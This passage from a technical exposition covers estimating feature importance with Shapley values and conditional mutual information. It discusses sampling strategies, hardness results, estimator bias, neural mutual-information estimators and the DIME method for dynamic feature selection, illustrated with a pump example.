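where w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ] and C(n,|S|) is the number of sets of that size. The sum leaves out the empty and full sets, and the coefficients have to add up to the information in the full set. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the pump, all six sets in the sum have a weight of 1/3 and the solution is 0.651, 0.151 and 0.151. This additive formula overstates the information in each of the six sets by about 0.1 bits, because it has no way to represent synergy.

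Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017 to explain individual predictions. It solves the problem on a random sample of sets, drawing each set with probability proportional to its weight, so very small and very large sets are drawn most often. With 30 features, 26% of the draws contain either one feature or 29, and only 1.7% contain 15.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not establish whether this method is unbiased, so they derived a version that provably is. In their experiments, the original had almost no bias, and the unbiased version had higher variance, so it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same error on four datasets. They also evaluated each sampled set together with its complement, which cut the number of samples the original needed by a factor of nine on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) proved that this pairing improves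 the regression estimate.

The benefit of pairing is easiest to see with orderings. If an analyst runs an ordering forwards and then backwards, every other feature comes before the switch in exactly one of the two runs. Half of each pairwise interaction therefore counts towards the switch's score, which is the correct share, and only interactions among three or more features cause sampling error. For the pump, one such pair of runs has a standard error of 0.003 bits, which would take about 780 runs to match with independent orderings.

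Covert and Lee also adapted the regression to SAGE by drawing a random case with each set. Because the variance falls as 1/M, they could use an early estimate of it to predict how many samples the stopping rule would require. Their predictions were too high at first and improved as samples accumulated. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* compares its method with random orderings, KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, a later regression method. It describes these three as the most effective general estimators.

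### Why a maximum is harder to sample

Sampling can safely omit most sets when the score is an average, because each set has so little weight, but a maximum may depend on a single set. If the sample misses that set, the score can be wrong by any amount. Catav and colleagues point out that a sampled maximum is only a lower bound on the true one. Even that is guaranteed only if the gains are exact, because estimation errors can push the largest of them too high. The 32,768 orderings of 50 genes they used covered at most one in 17 billion of each gene's conditioning sets. They chose that number because the ranking had settled by then, but an unsampled set could still give a larger gain.

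Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, provides an extreme example. It splits a secret into shares so that chosen groups of shares reveal it and all other groups reveal nothing. The designer can choose any groups, as long as adding shares to a revealing group never hides the secret again. Suppose the output is a secret bit and the features are its shares. Any 15 of the first 29 features reveal the bit, and a thirtieth helps only when added to one particular group of 14. The thirtieth feature's maximum score is 1 bit, but a search that evaluates sets finds that maximum only if it tries the right one of 77.6 million groups of 14. The feature's average score is less than a billionth of a bit, so a sampled average of zero is almost exactly right.

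### Parity over k bits

Whether a sample finds a maximum also depends on how the analyst draws the sets. Suppose the output is the parity of k independent fair bits, which may be among many irrelevant features. Each of the k bits adds 1 bit of information about the output when the observer already knows the other k − 1, and nothing otherwise.

In a random ordering, each of the k bits is equally likely to be the last of the k, so it follows all its partners with probability 1/k, regardless of any irrelevant features. A uniformly drawn subset includes each of the other features with probability 1/2, so it contains all k − 1 partners with probability 2^−(k−1).

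| Bits in the parity | Chance per ordering | Orderings for a 95% chance of finding the maximum | Chance per uniform subset | Subsets for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 8 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 29 | 1/512 | 1,533 |
| 20 | 1/20 | 59 | 1/524,288 | 1.57 million |

Orderings do better because they make every size of conditioning set equally likely, and nearly complete sets contain all the partners, whereas most uniform subsets contain only about half of the features. The average over orderings is also easy to estimate for k-bit parity. It is 1/k bits, and its standard error after M orderings is √((k−1)/M) times that average, so 900 orderings estimate a ten-bit parity score to within about 10%.

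As with three-bit parity, greedy search from the empty set gets no signal until it has selected k − 1 of the bits, and looking two features ahead helps only when just two bits are missing.

### Savings from structure

An analyst who knows something about the data can rule out many sets in advance. Catav and colleagues suggest that in genetics only interactions among two, three or four genes may be significant. Suppose every larger conditioning set contains a subset of at most three genes that gives the scored gene at least as large a gain. The maximum can then be found among the sets of at most three. For 50 genes, this means evaluating about 250,000 sets in total instead of 10¹⁵. If returns always diminish, the empty set gives the maximum, which equals the marginal score.

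Bounds can also remove sets without any assumption about the size of interactions. Information never falls as features are added, so a feature's gain given any set that contains S is at most

I(Y; all features) − I(Y;S)

If the search has already found a gain larger than the bound for S, it can skip S and every set that contains S. In the pump example with four readings of the switch, one reading alone gives 0.549 bits. Any conditioning set that contains another reading leaves at most 0.954 − 0.549 = 0.406 bits to gain, so the search can discard 28 of the 32 conditioning sets at once. The bound works well when a few features carry most of the information. It doesn't help with parity, because no incomplete set of the bits carries any information, so the bound stays at 1 bit.

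This is a form of branch and bound, which researchers have used for feature selection since the 1970s. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the method is exact when adding features never lowers the measure. True mutual information meets that condition, but the measured accuracy of trained models may not.

Features can also be structured by position. In a sentence, the effect of "not" depends mostly on nearby words. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use this to score features that lie along a line, such as words, or on a grid, such as pixels. L-Shapley computes a feature's Shapley value in a smaller game whose only players are the feature and its neighbours up to k steps away. On a line this takes 2^(2k) · n model evaluations, which is 4,800 for 300 words and k = 2. C-Shapley keeps only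 unbroken runs of words that include the scored word, so the number of evaluations grows as k² · n. It weights a run of u words by 2/[u(u+1)(u+2)]. If k is large enough to reach every feature, these weights give the exact Shapley values of any game where separate runs contribute additively.

Chen and colleagues bound the expected error of both methods. For L-Shapley, a feature must be nearly independent of everything outside its neighbourhood given any subset of its chosen neighbours, whether or not the output is also known. If the remaining dependence is at most ε, by a slightly stricter measure than CMI, the expected error is at most 4ε. The bound for C-Shapley is 6ε, but a similar condition must hold for the gaps between runs. Parity breaks the condition that applies when the output is known. Distant bits of a parity are independent, but they determine one another once the output and the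 remaining bits are known, and L-Shapley would score them at zero.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three text classifiers, with a budget of four model evaluations per word. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both methods beat the alternatives on news articles. C-Shapley did best by a large margin on questions and answers, where L-Shapley with one neighbour on each side did poorly, probably because the classifier relied on longer phrases. The test measures influence on the model, so it does not show how close the scores were to the exact Shapley values. They also replaced hidden words with blank padding, which does not give the conditional distributions that CMI requires.

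Grouping features shortens the calculation whether or not they have positions. Dividing a 784-pixel image into 16 square patches leaves 65,536 sets, few enough to enumerate if each evaluation is fast. Grouping copies also makes maxima easier to find. If a ten-bit parity has eleven readings of one bit, a given reading reaches its maximum only when the nine other bits come before it and the ten other readings come after it, which happens in one in 1.8 million orderings. Keeping only one reading raises the chance to one in ten and leaves the maximum the same. Catav and colleagues extend this to strongly correlated features, where solving a much smaller problem gives approximate maxima.

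### What the hardness results rule out

Most results on the difficulty of exact computation concern SHAP scores, which are Shapley values for a model's prediction in one case. The value of a set of inputs is usually the expected prediction given the case's values for those inputs. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) shows that SHAP scores can be used to count the input combinations for which a model outputs 1. When all three of the pump's inputs are 1, the output is 1 and its average over all combinations is 3/8, so the scores add up to 5/8. Multiplying 1 − 5/8 by the eight possible combinations gives 3, the number that make the pump run. The same arithmetic would count the solutions of a logical formula with hundreds of inputs. Counting such solutions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions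 to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Computing a single mutual information can be as great an obstacle as the number of conditioning sets. The switch's marginal score rises with the proportion of power-line states in which at least one line is live. If we replaced the two lines with a complicated formula and knew that score to enough decimal places, we could calculate how many inputs satisfy the formula.

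Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average prediction, up to a polynomial factor. For n binary features, their method finds the total value of all sets of each size by computing the average prediction under n + 1 altered feature distributions and solving a system of linear equations, without evaluating each set separately. SHAP scores are therefore tractable for linear regression and decision trees with independent features, but #P-hard for logistic regression.

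Dependence between features makes the problem harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that exact scores are #P-hard to compute when the feature distribution is the observed dataset. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues find in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) that this difficulty disappears for decision trees if the hidden features are drawn independently of the known ones. This helps little with CMI, which depends on the conditional distributions.

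*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised method can guarantee a small relative error for every formula that is an OR of ANDs, or always determine which of two features scores higher. This is compatible with the guarantee for random orderings, which limits the absolute error. An estimate of zero for the secret-sharing feature is off by less than a billionth of a bit, but its relative error is 100%. The number of orderings needed to rank two features grows as 1/δ², where δ is the difference between their scores.

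These are worst-case results, so particular kinds of problem can still have fast methods. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* also gives a polynomial-time method for a restricted class of logic circuits with independent inputs. Vidal and Ferry make the same point about choosing the best subset of features for a linear regression, which is NP-hard but has a branch-and-bound method that handles up to 100,000 features.

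## Estimating conditional information from limited data

Sampling and structure reduce the number of conditioning sets, but an analyst still has to estimate the conditional information given each set from a finite number of cases. This gets harder as the sets grow, because k known binary features split the data into 2^k cells, one for each combination of values, and each cell needs enough cases to compare the new feature with the output.

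### The upward bias of counting

The simplest estimator replaces each probability in the formula with the corresponding proportion in the sample. The estimate can never be negative, so when the true CMI is zero, any chance association in the sample makes the estimate too high.

The chi-squared result for marginal scores extends to CMI. For a feature that adds nothing, Mielniczuk gives the degrees of freedom as (I − 1)(J − 1)K, where the feature has I values, the output has J, and the known features have K combinations. With k known features and all variables binary, this equals 2^k, which is also the mean of the chi-squared variable. That variable is 2N times the estimate in natural-log units (nats), so the average estimate is 2^k/(2N) nats, or 2^k/(2N ln 2) bits.

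| Known binary features | Cells | Average estimate with 1,000 cases, true CMI zero (bits) | Cases needed to bring it down to 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0007 | 72 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003 | 289 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.023 | 2,308 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.185 | 18,466 |

When conditioning on eight irrelevant features, the estimate for a coin flip would on average exceed 0.156 bits, the true value for power line B given the switch. A feature with ten values has nine times the bias of a binary one, so estimating from counts also favours features with many values. Cells in which the output never varies, such as those where the pump's switch is off, add no bias.

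The bias matters less in greedy selection, because all the candidates in a round have the same conditioning set. If they also have the same number of values, their estimates rise by similar amounts. The bias matters more for a subset-maximum score, because the search compares sets of different sizes and larger sets have more bias.

Subtracting the expected bias does not remove the random variation. Suppose a feature really adds 0.01 bits and an analyst tests it on 1,000 cases at a significance threshold of 0.05. By the chi-squared approximation, the test detects the feature 96% of the time when no other features are known, but only about 15% of the time when eight others are known.

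The approximation fails when cells have very few cases. For ten known features and 1,000 cases, the formula gives 0.739 bits, but the true average for independent fair bits is about 0.16. A cell with a single case shows no uncertainty about the output, so no feature can appear to reduce it. With more known features, the estimate falls towards zero whether or not the candidate feature is useful. This stopped the exact criterion on the Gisette data after 13 features.

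Scores averaged over feature subsets combine both errors. Suppose 30 features and the output are all independent fair bits, and no two of the 1,000 cases have the same feature values. The full set of features then appears to determine the output, so the estimated scores add up to about 1 bit, an average of about 0.033 bits per feature.

### Nearest neighbours

Continuous features have no natural cells. An analyst can sort their values into bins, but Mielniczuk warns that binning loses information and that a good bin width is hard to choose, especially with many variables. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed an alternative in 2004 that adapts to how densely the cases lie. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) extends it to data that are partly discrete:

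1. For each case, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two cases is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y.
2. Count the other cases within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y.
3. Compute ψ(m) + ln N − ln(n_x + 1) − ln(n_y + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm.
4. Average the results over all cases.

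If X and Y were independent, about n_x·n_y/N cases would be close in both. The third step is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of m to that number. When several cases have identical values, the distance can be zero, and the method then replaces m with the number of cases at distance zero. The method becomes the counting estimator on purely discrete data and Kraskov's estimator on purely continuous data.

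The conditional version makes the same comparison among cases with similar values of S. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a conditional estimator for mixed data and proves that it converges to the true CMI as the sample grows. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures using Multi-Dimensional Adaptive Histograms* (2021) instead uses bins whose boundaries are fitted to the data.

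Neighbours become less similar as the number of variables grows. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over a cube, a box that contains five of them covers 7% of each variable's range in two dimensions, 59% in ten and 77% in twenty. In ten dimensions, a case's neighbours can therefore have quite different values of the features the analyst meant to hold fixed.

One response is to compress the features first. *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami et al., 2019) trains a neural network to map each feature, which may be a whole time series, to a few numbers, and then applies the nearest-neighbour CMI estimator to those numbers. The training has to preserve redundant information. If two features are copies and the network only has to predict the output from both, it can discard one without predicting any worse, and that feature's marginal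 score would wrongly be zero. Yang and colleagues therefore drop random features during training, so that each feature's numbers have to be useful without the others.

Keeping the conditioning sets small also saves data. One procedure starts with the empty set, increases the size step by step, and discards a feature as soon as some set makes it independent of the output. At the end, it tests the discarded features again, given those that remain. It fails on a two-input XOR because it discards both inputs at the first step and has nothing left to condition on when it tests them again.

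### Neural lower bounds

Mutual information neural estimation, or MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns estimation into an optimisation problem. For any bounded function T of the two variables,

I(X;Y) ≥ E[T(x,y)] − ln E[exp T(x,y′)]

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs in which y′ comes from a different, randomly chosen case. MINE uses a neural network for T and trains it to maximize the right side. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x,y)/[p(x)p(y)].

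This gives mutual information, so a CMI requires subtraction. *HiMaCon* (2025), a robotics paper, combines four MINE estimates:

I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X and Y;Z) − I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

The result is no longer a lower bound, because two of the four terms are subtracted, and it combines the errors of all four estimates. Another common step is to compress the variables before estimation, which *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) describes as routine for high-dimensional CMI.

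*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that no method can guarantee a large lower bound without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then with N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. Certifying a few hundred bits would therefore take far more samples than anyone could collect.

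MINE's second term is hard to estimate from limited data because its average of exponentials can depend mostly on very rare pairs. An event with a probability of 1/N or less is missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time. Belghazi and colleagues published a proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it.

The theorem is less restrictive for feature scores than it sounds, because the ceiling with 1,000 cases is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, and no feature can provide more than 1 bit about a yes-or-no output. The four-term formula can still be inaccurate, because it includes the information that features share. Two jointly Gaussian thermometer readings with a correlation of 0.999 share 4.5 bits, so a 5% error in that term would exceed B's true value given the switch. Subtracting I(Y;S) from I(Y;S and X_i) avoids this problem, since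 neither term can exceed the entropy of the output.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies in H(Y) − H(Y|X) separately, by training one model to predict Y without X and another to predict Y from X, then measuring each model's log loss. The difference is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the mutual information, but it can reach large values with a feasible number of samples. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimators can also be reliable if the dependence involves only a few hidden dimensions, the network can represent it, and the sample is large enough to resolve it. If the dependence involves many dimensions, even the largest realistic sample may be too small.

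### The hardness of testing for conditional independence

Testing only whether the CMI is zero can be as hard as estimating it. Mielniczuk cites a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous variables, if a test's false positive rate is at most α for every distribution in which the feature adds nothing, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most α. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random with probability α.

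Conditional information is hard to test when the known features S are continuous, because one of them could encode the candidate feature in its distant decimal places. The candidate would then add no information for an observer who knew S exactly, but no finite sample could distinguish this from a case where it adds some. A usable test must exclude such distributions, for example by assuming that the output's probabilities change smoothly with S. Discrete features with few combinations avoid the problem because the same values of S recur. An analyst can then shuffle the candidate's values among samples with the same S and compare the original estimate with the shuffled ones, without relying on the chi-squared approximation.

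### Vector copulas and estimators trained in advance

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, reduce the data needed by modeling the individual distributions of X and Y separately from the dependence between them. They use flexible neural networks to learn each distribution and convert each variable to a uniform scale. They then describe the dependence, called the copula, with a much simpler model, a mixture of up to 32 Gaussian components, and use held-out data to choose the number of components. Mutual information depends only on the copula.

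In tests on synthetic data with up to 64 dimensions and 10,000 cases, the method was consistently among the best. On pairs of 16-by-16 images compressed to 16 numbers each, where the true value was 7, it gave 6.53 for one type of image and 5.02 for another, compared with 5.46 and 5.39 for MINE. The theory assumes continuous variables, so it does not cover a class label or a binary feature.

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict mutual information from samples. The training data were 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information between 0 and 40 nats, each with 2 to 32 dimensions and 10 to 500 samples. The trained network estimates the mutual information of a new dataset in a single pass. The table gives the mean squared error, in nats squared.

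| Estimator | Familiar distributions, 10–100 samples | Familiar, 300–500 samples | New distributions, 10–100 samples | New, 300–500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 3.1 | 0.28 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Kraskov's nearest neighbours | 30 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Vector copulas | 15 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| MINE | 6,300 | 120,000 | 7,100 | 33,000 |

MIST has by far the lowest errors, though vector copulas and MINE were designed for larger samples, and the vector-copula method failed on nearly half of the smallest datasets. But even a squared error of 8.8 nats squared corresponds to an error of about 3 nats, several times the entropy of a yes-or-no output. These averages include distributions with very high mutual information, so they are a poor guide to accuracy near zero, where many feature scores lie. Gritsai and colleagues warn that MIST may fail on discrete data and on distributions far from its training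 set.

Two newer estimators work on the same principle. *InfoAtlas* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that outputs a ready-made function T for MINE's formula. For data with too many dimensions, it averages the information over random low-dimensional projections, which is a different quantity from mutual information. *ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) adds noise to the samples and measures how much knowing one variable helps a network remove the noise from the other. On 40 tasks with 2 to 100 dimensions, ALICE had an average error of 0.092 nats with 1,000 samples, compared with 0.195 for the best competitor. With 10,000 samples, ALICE's error fell to 0.060.

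Neither the vector-copula method nor any of these pretrained estimators estimates CMI directly, so an analyst has to subtract one mutual information estimate from another. ALICE's error with 1,000 samples is 0.13 bits, and two errors of that size in opposite directions would together exceed B's true CMI given the switch. MIST also failed tests of consistency between its estimates for related sets of variables, so the difference between two of them could even be negative. ALICE may be the easiest to extend to CMI, because its training includes predicting some variables given a random selection of others.

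### Learning the feature weights jointly

*MINERVA* estimates the dependence between the output and all the features at once, instead of making a separate estimate for each conditioning set. It multiplies each feature by a weight and feeds the weighted features to MINE's network. Training first fixes every weight at 1 so that the network can learn the dependence, then trains the weights as well, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. MINERVA keeps the features whose weights stay above a small threshold.

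One test had 30 discrete features and an output that showed whether two of them were equal. Neither of the two was informative alone. With 50,000 cases, the feature-selection method MINERVA chose only those two, while five of the six other methods kept all 30. In a harder test with 40 features, MINERVA was the only method to find all ten relevant ones. It showed no such gains on fraud data with 3 million transactions and 214 features, where it kept 160 features and scored 0.746 on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.750 using all 214. A stronger penalty reduced the number of features to 90 and the score to 0.736.

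Multiplying a feature by any nonzero number leaves its mutual information with the output unchanged, so the size of a MINERVA weight depends on the network and the penalty and is not a CMI value. MINERVA therefore chooses a set of features but does not measure how much each one adds.

### Confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance

Gnasso's intervals for a version of SAGE combine error from the finite number of cases with error from estimating the distribution of the hidden features. The method splits the data into three parts and scores the cases in each part with a distribution fitted to the other two. For each case, it samples 30 feature orderings and draws 20 sets of values for the hidden features.

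Squaring an error based on a noisy average would bias the result upwards. Gnasso therefore splits the 20 draws in half, computes the error from each half, and multiplies the two errors.

The proof that 95% intervals have the right coverage needs several assumptions:

- The features are continuous, and their density stays above some positive number throughout a bounded region.
- The errors in the prediction model and in the fitted feature distribution both shrink faster than N^(−1/4).
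- The scores of individual cases vary, which they do not for a feature that adds nothing to any set.

Gaussian features, which Gnasso uses in most of the simulations, already break the first assumption, yet coverage was good when they were independent. In the simulation with a useless feature, the test also kept its false positive rate at 5%. Strong correlation did more damage. With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, the intervals for one of them got worse as the sample grew:

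| Cases | Actual standard deviation of the score | Average reported standard error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The reported error shrinks at the usual rate, but the actual error barely changes. When Gnasso fitted a Gaussian dependence to two features whose dependence was not Gaussian, interval coverage fell to 80% and 88%. Gnasso recommends scoring nearly collinear features as a group, or estimating the standard error by resampling the data. The intervals are for scores that divide up the variance of a model's predictions, not for CMI.

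### Whether scarce data favour low-order scores

The limits on estimation are a good reason to use scores with small conditioning sets. JMI conditions on one feature at a time, so with binary features and 1,000 cases its bias is about 0.001 bits per term, compared with 0.185 bits for a CMI given eight features. On Gisette, most pairwise criteria beat the exact one, which fits this argument.

The argument for low-order scores depends on the sample size and on how the output depends on the features. With 50,000 cases, the bias with eight known features is only 0.004 bits. Low-order scores also miss high-order combinations such as parity at any sample size. If the sample is too small to measure such combinations, an analyst can't tell from the data whether they exist, so an analyst who uses low-order scores is assuming that they don't matter.

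Other assumptions can save as much data without limiting the size of the conditioning set. Mielniczuk notes that for jointly Gaussian variables the CMI is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the output after removing the linear effect of S. With 1,000 cases and eight known features, the bias of this estimate is about 0.0007 bits, because the analyst estimates one correlation instead of comparing 256 cells. But this estimate can miss any nonlinear dependence, including XOR.

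A flexible predictor is a compromise between these extremes. It can learn from cases with different values of S, and measuring its log loss on held-out cases prevents random features, such as coin flips, from appearing relevant because the predictor overfit the training data. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the predictor can learn the relevant interactions for every conditioning set in the score from the available cases.

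## Training one network to predict from any set of features

A score that uses many conditioning sets needs predictions from many sets of features, and training a separate model for each set is usually too slow. In amortised estimation, an analyst instead trains a single network, called an any-subset predictor, to predict the output from whichever features are known. Each new conditioning set then requires only an evaluation of the network.

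Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training case and a random set S of features.
2. Replace the values of all the features outside S with zeros, and give the network a mask, which marks each feature as known or hidden.
3. Let the network give each output value a probability, q(y|x_S), and compute the log loss.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss.

The mask lets the network distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. Without it, three zeros in the pump example could mean that the switch is off and both lines are dead, so the pump is certainly off. They could also mean that all three features are hidden, in which case the pump runs with probability 3/8.

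For any known values x_S, the expected log loss is H(Y|x_S) + D(p(y|x_S) ‖ q(y|x_S)), where p is the true distribution and q is the network's prediction. The network cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A sufficiently flexible network therefore minimises its loss by learning p(y|x_S) for every set S that can occur in training, as long as the choice of S does not depend on the output or the hidden values.

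### The fall in loss when a feature appears

When the analyst reveals X_i, the loss on a single case falls by

Δ = log₂ q(y|x_S,x_i) − log₂ q(y|x_S)

If the network gives the true probabilities, the divergence is zero both before and after it sees X_i. The expected fall in loss is then I(Y;X_i|x_S), for the same reason that LOCO's score equals the CMI under log loss. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2024) proves this identity and builds an estimator on it.

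Suppose the pump's switch is on and the network then learns the state of power line B.

| B | C | Pump | Chance of this case | Probability given to the outcome before B | After B | Fall in loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | either | runs | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.415 |
| dead | live | runs | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.585 |
| dead | dead | off | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

The loss falls by 0.311 bits on average, which is B's CMI when the switch is on. The loss rises in the second row because a dead line makes a running pump look less likely. The falls have a standard deviation of 0.57 bits, so an analyst needs about 3,250 cases with the switch on to reduce the standard error to 0.01 bits.

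The fall in loss when X_i is added to S, averaged over all held-out cases, is an estimate of I(Y;X_i|S). The held-out cases already include values of X_i, so the analyst doesn't have to model how the features depend on one another. The estimates also obey the chain rule exactly. If the features are added one at a time, in any order, the falls add up to the loss with no features minus the loss with all of them, even if the network predicts badly. Estimates from separately fitted estimators may not add up this way.

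### The error of an imperfect network

A real network's expected loss exceeds the true entropy by its divergence from the true probabilities. This happens both before and after it sees X_i, so the expected fall in loss is

I(Y;X_i|x_S) + D( p(y|x_S) ‖ q(y|x_S) ) − E[ D( p(y|x_S,X_i) ‖ q(y|x_S,X_i) ) ]

where the expectation runs over the values of X_i. Gadgil and colleagues point out that the error can have either sign and disappears as the network approaches the true probabilities. Different faults in a pump model have very different effects on the estimated value of B when the switch is on.

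| The network's fault | Divergence before B | Average divergence after B | Estimated value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
| gives a running pump 50% instead of 75% before it knows B | 0.189 | 0 | 0.500 |
| ignores B and stays at 75% | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| gives a running pump 5% instead of 50% when B is dead | 0 | 0.599 | −0.288 |

A negative estimate is clearly wrong, since true CMI is never negative, but the other two errors can't be detected without the true values. A mediocre predictor can still give good estimates, because its divergences before and after a feature is added cancel if they are equal. Using more held-out cases reduces only the sampling noise. If the network has failed to learn an XOR, its estimates for both inputs will be about zero however many cases the analyst uses.

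### Which sets the network sees in training

Any distribution of masks works in theory if it gives every set a positive probability. But a network has limited capacity and training time, so in practice it predicts best from the kinds of sets it has seen most often.

The simplest way to draw a mask is to flip a coin for each feature, but most of the resulting sets contain about half of the features. Gadgil and colleagues instead draw the size of the set first, with every size equally likely, and then choose that many features at random. Even with 30 features, the two methods produce very different distributions of set sizes.

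| Number of known features | Coin flips | Size drawn first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.00004% | 9.7% |
| 13 to 17 | 64% | 16% |
| 29 or 30 | 0.000003% | 6.5% |

Choosing features by coin flips during training would almost never produce the sets that marginal and leave-one-out scores need. Drawing the set size first suits the subset-averaged score, because Shapley weights also give conditioning sets of each size the same total weight. It also helps with interactions, as random orderings do. For a ten-bit parity, the network receives all ten bits in one in 11 training examples when the size is drawn first, but in only one in 1,024 with coin flips.

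Neither method can cover every set. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, so 100 million training examples would include fewer than one in ten of them, and the network has to generalise to the rest. This reduces accuracy. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) cites a comparison in which training a separate model for each set quite consistently gave better estimates of a model's expected prediction than training a single shared one. Errors in the network especially affect a subset-maximum score, because a search for the largest value tends to find sets whose values the network overestimates.

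### Sampling the unseen features

The fall in loss is easy to compute for past cases, where the analyst knows both X_i and the output. A doctor deciding whether to order a test knows neither. One solution is to model the features as well as the output, draw plausible values of X_i given what is known, and see how much each value would reduce the predictor's uncertainty:

I(Y;X_i|x_S) ≈ H(q(y|x_S)) − average of H(q(y|x_S,x_i)) over the sampled values x_i

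EDDI, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this generative approach. Its partial variational autoencoder converts any number of known features into a probability distribution over a short code. It then draws codes from this distribution and turns each one into values for the unseen features.

Arbitrary conditional flows are another way to predict unseen features from any set of known ones. A flow passes random noise through a series of reversible transformations, which here depend on the known features. It can therefore draw values for the unseen features and calculate the probability density of any given values. If the flow can also condition on the output, an analyst can use the symmetry of mutual information to measure how much the output would reduce uncertainty about X_i.

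A generative model can learn from cases without outputs, but its samples have to preserve the dependence between features. Suppose the pump dataset includes D, the copy of the switch reading, and the switch is on. D then adds no information. A sampler that ignores the dependence would set D to "off" half of the time, a combination that never occurs in the predictor's training data. If the predictor then assigned probability 1 to the pump being off, D's estimated value would be 0.406 bits instead of 0.

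Sampling is also slow because the program has to repeat it for every candidate feature. With 50 samples for each of 784 pixels, one choice takes 39,200 predictions. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues on MNIST's handwritten digits, EDDI trained in 0.39 hours, but training and evaluation together took 48 hours. Their method took 4.9 hours to train and very little time to evaluate.

### DIME

That method, discriminative mutual information estimation or DIME, avoids sampling by training a second network to predict the fall in loss. The predictor network f gives the output's probabilities from any set of known features. The value network v takes the same input and gives one number for each feature, its estimated CMI. Training minimises the predictor's log loss and, for the value network, the squared error

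( v_i(x_S) − Δ )²

where Δ is the fall in the predictor's loss when it sees X_i. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, and the mean of Δ is the CMI if the predictor is right. Gadgil and colleagues accordingly prove that the two objectives have a joint optimum at which f gives p(y|x_S) and v_i gives I(Y;X_i|x_S) for every feature. The proof assumes networks flexible enough to represent any function. For numerical outputs and squared-error loss, they prove a similar result in which v_i gives the expected reduction in the output's variance.

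Like Covert and colleagues, they start with random sets and later switch to the sets the current policy produces. They train only the predictor at first. The policy sometimes chooses at random, but less often as training goes on. They also restrict each estimate to the range a true CMI can take, from zero to the entropy of the predictor's current output. Without this limit, some estimates on photographs were impossibly high. The limit prevents negative estimates like the −0.288 bits in the pump example, but would not correct the 0.500.

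Networks that directly name the next feature can't support decisions that depend on the size of its CMI, such as when to stop. DIME can. If feature i costs c_i, it acquires the feature with the largest v_i/c_i, and one trained model works with any of three stopping rules:

- Budget: stop when the total cost reaches a limit.
- Confidence: stop when the entropy of the prediction is low enough.
- Penalty: stop when the largest v_i/c_i falls below a threshold λ.

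Gadgil and colleagues prefer the penalty because it lets the number of features vary between cases. If no test will settle a patient's diagnosis, a confidence rule requires all of them, while the penalty rule can stop early and save the cost of the rest. They prove that the best policy with a limit on average cost does at least as well as the best policy that must meet the same limit in every case. This follows because any policy that meets the limit in every case also meets it on average. The proof covers the best possible policies, not DIME's greedy one.

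For the pump, with a cost of 1 per reading and λ = 0.2 bits, exact estimates produce the policy that reads 1.75 features on average and always determines the output. With λ = 0.4 bits, the policy stops after reading the switch, because neither line then provides more than 0.311 bits. The rule can also stop far too soon. If the only features are the two inputs of an XOR, both have a CMI of zero at the start, so the program acquires neither.

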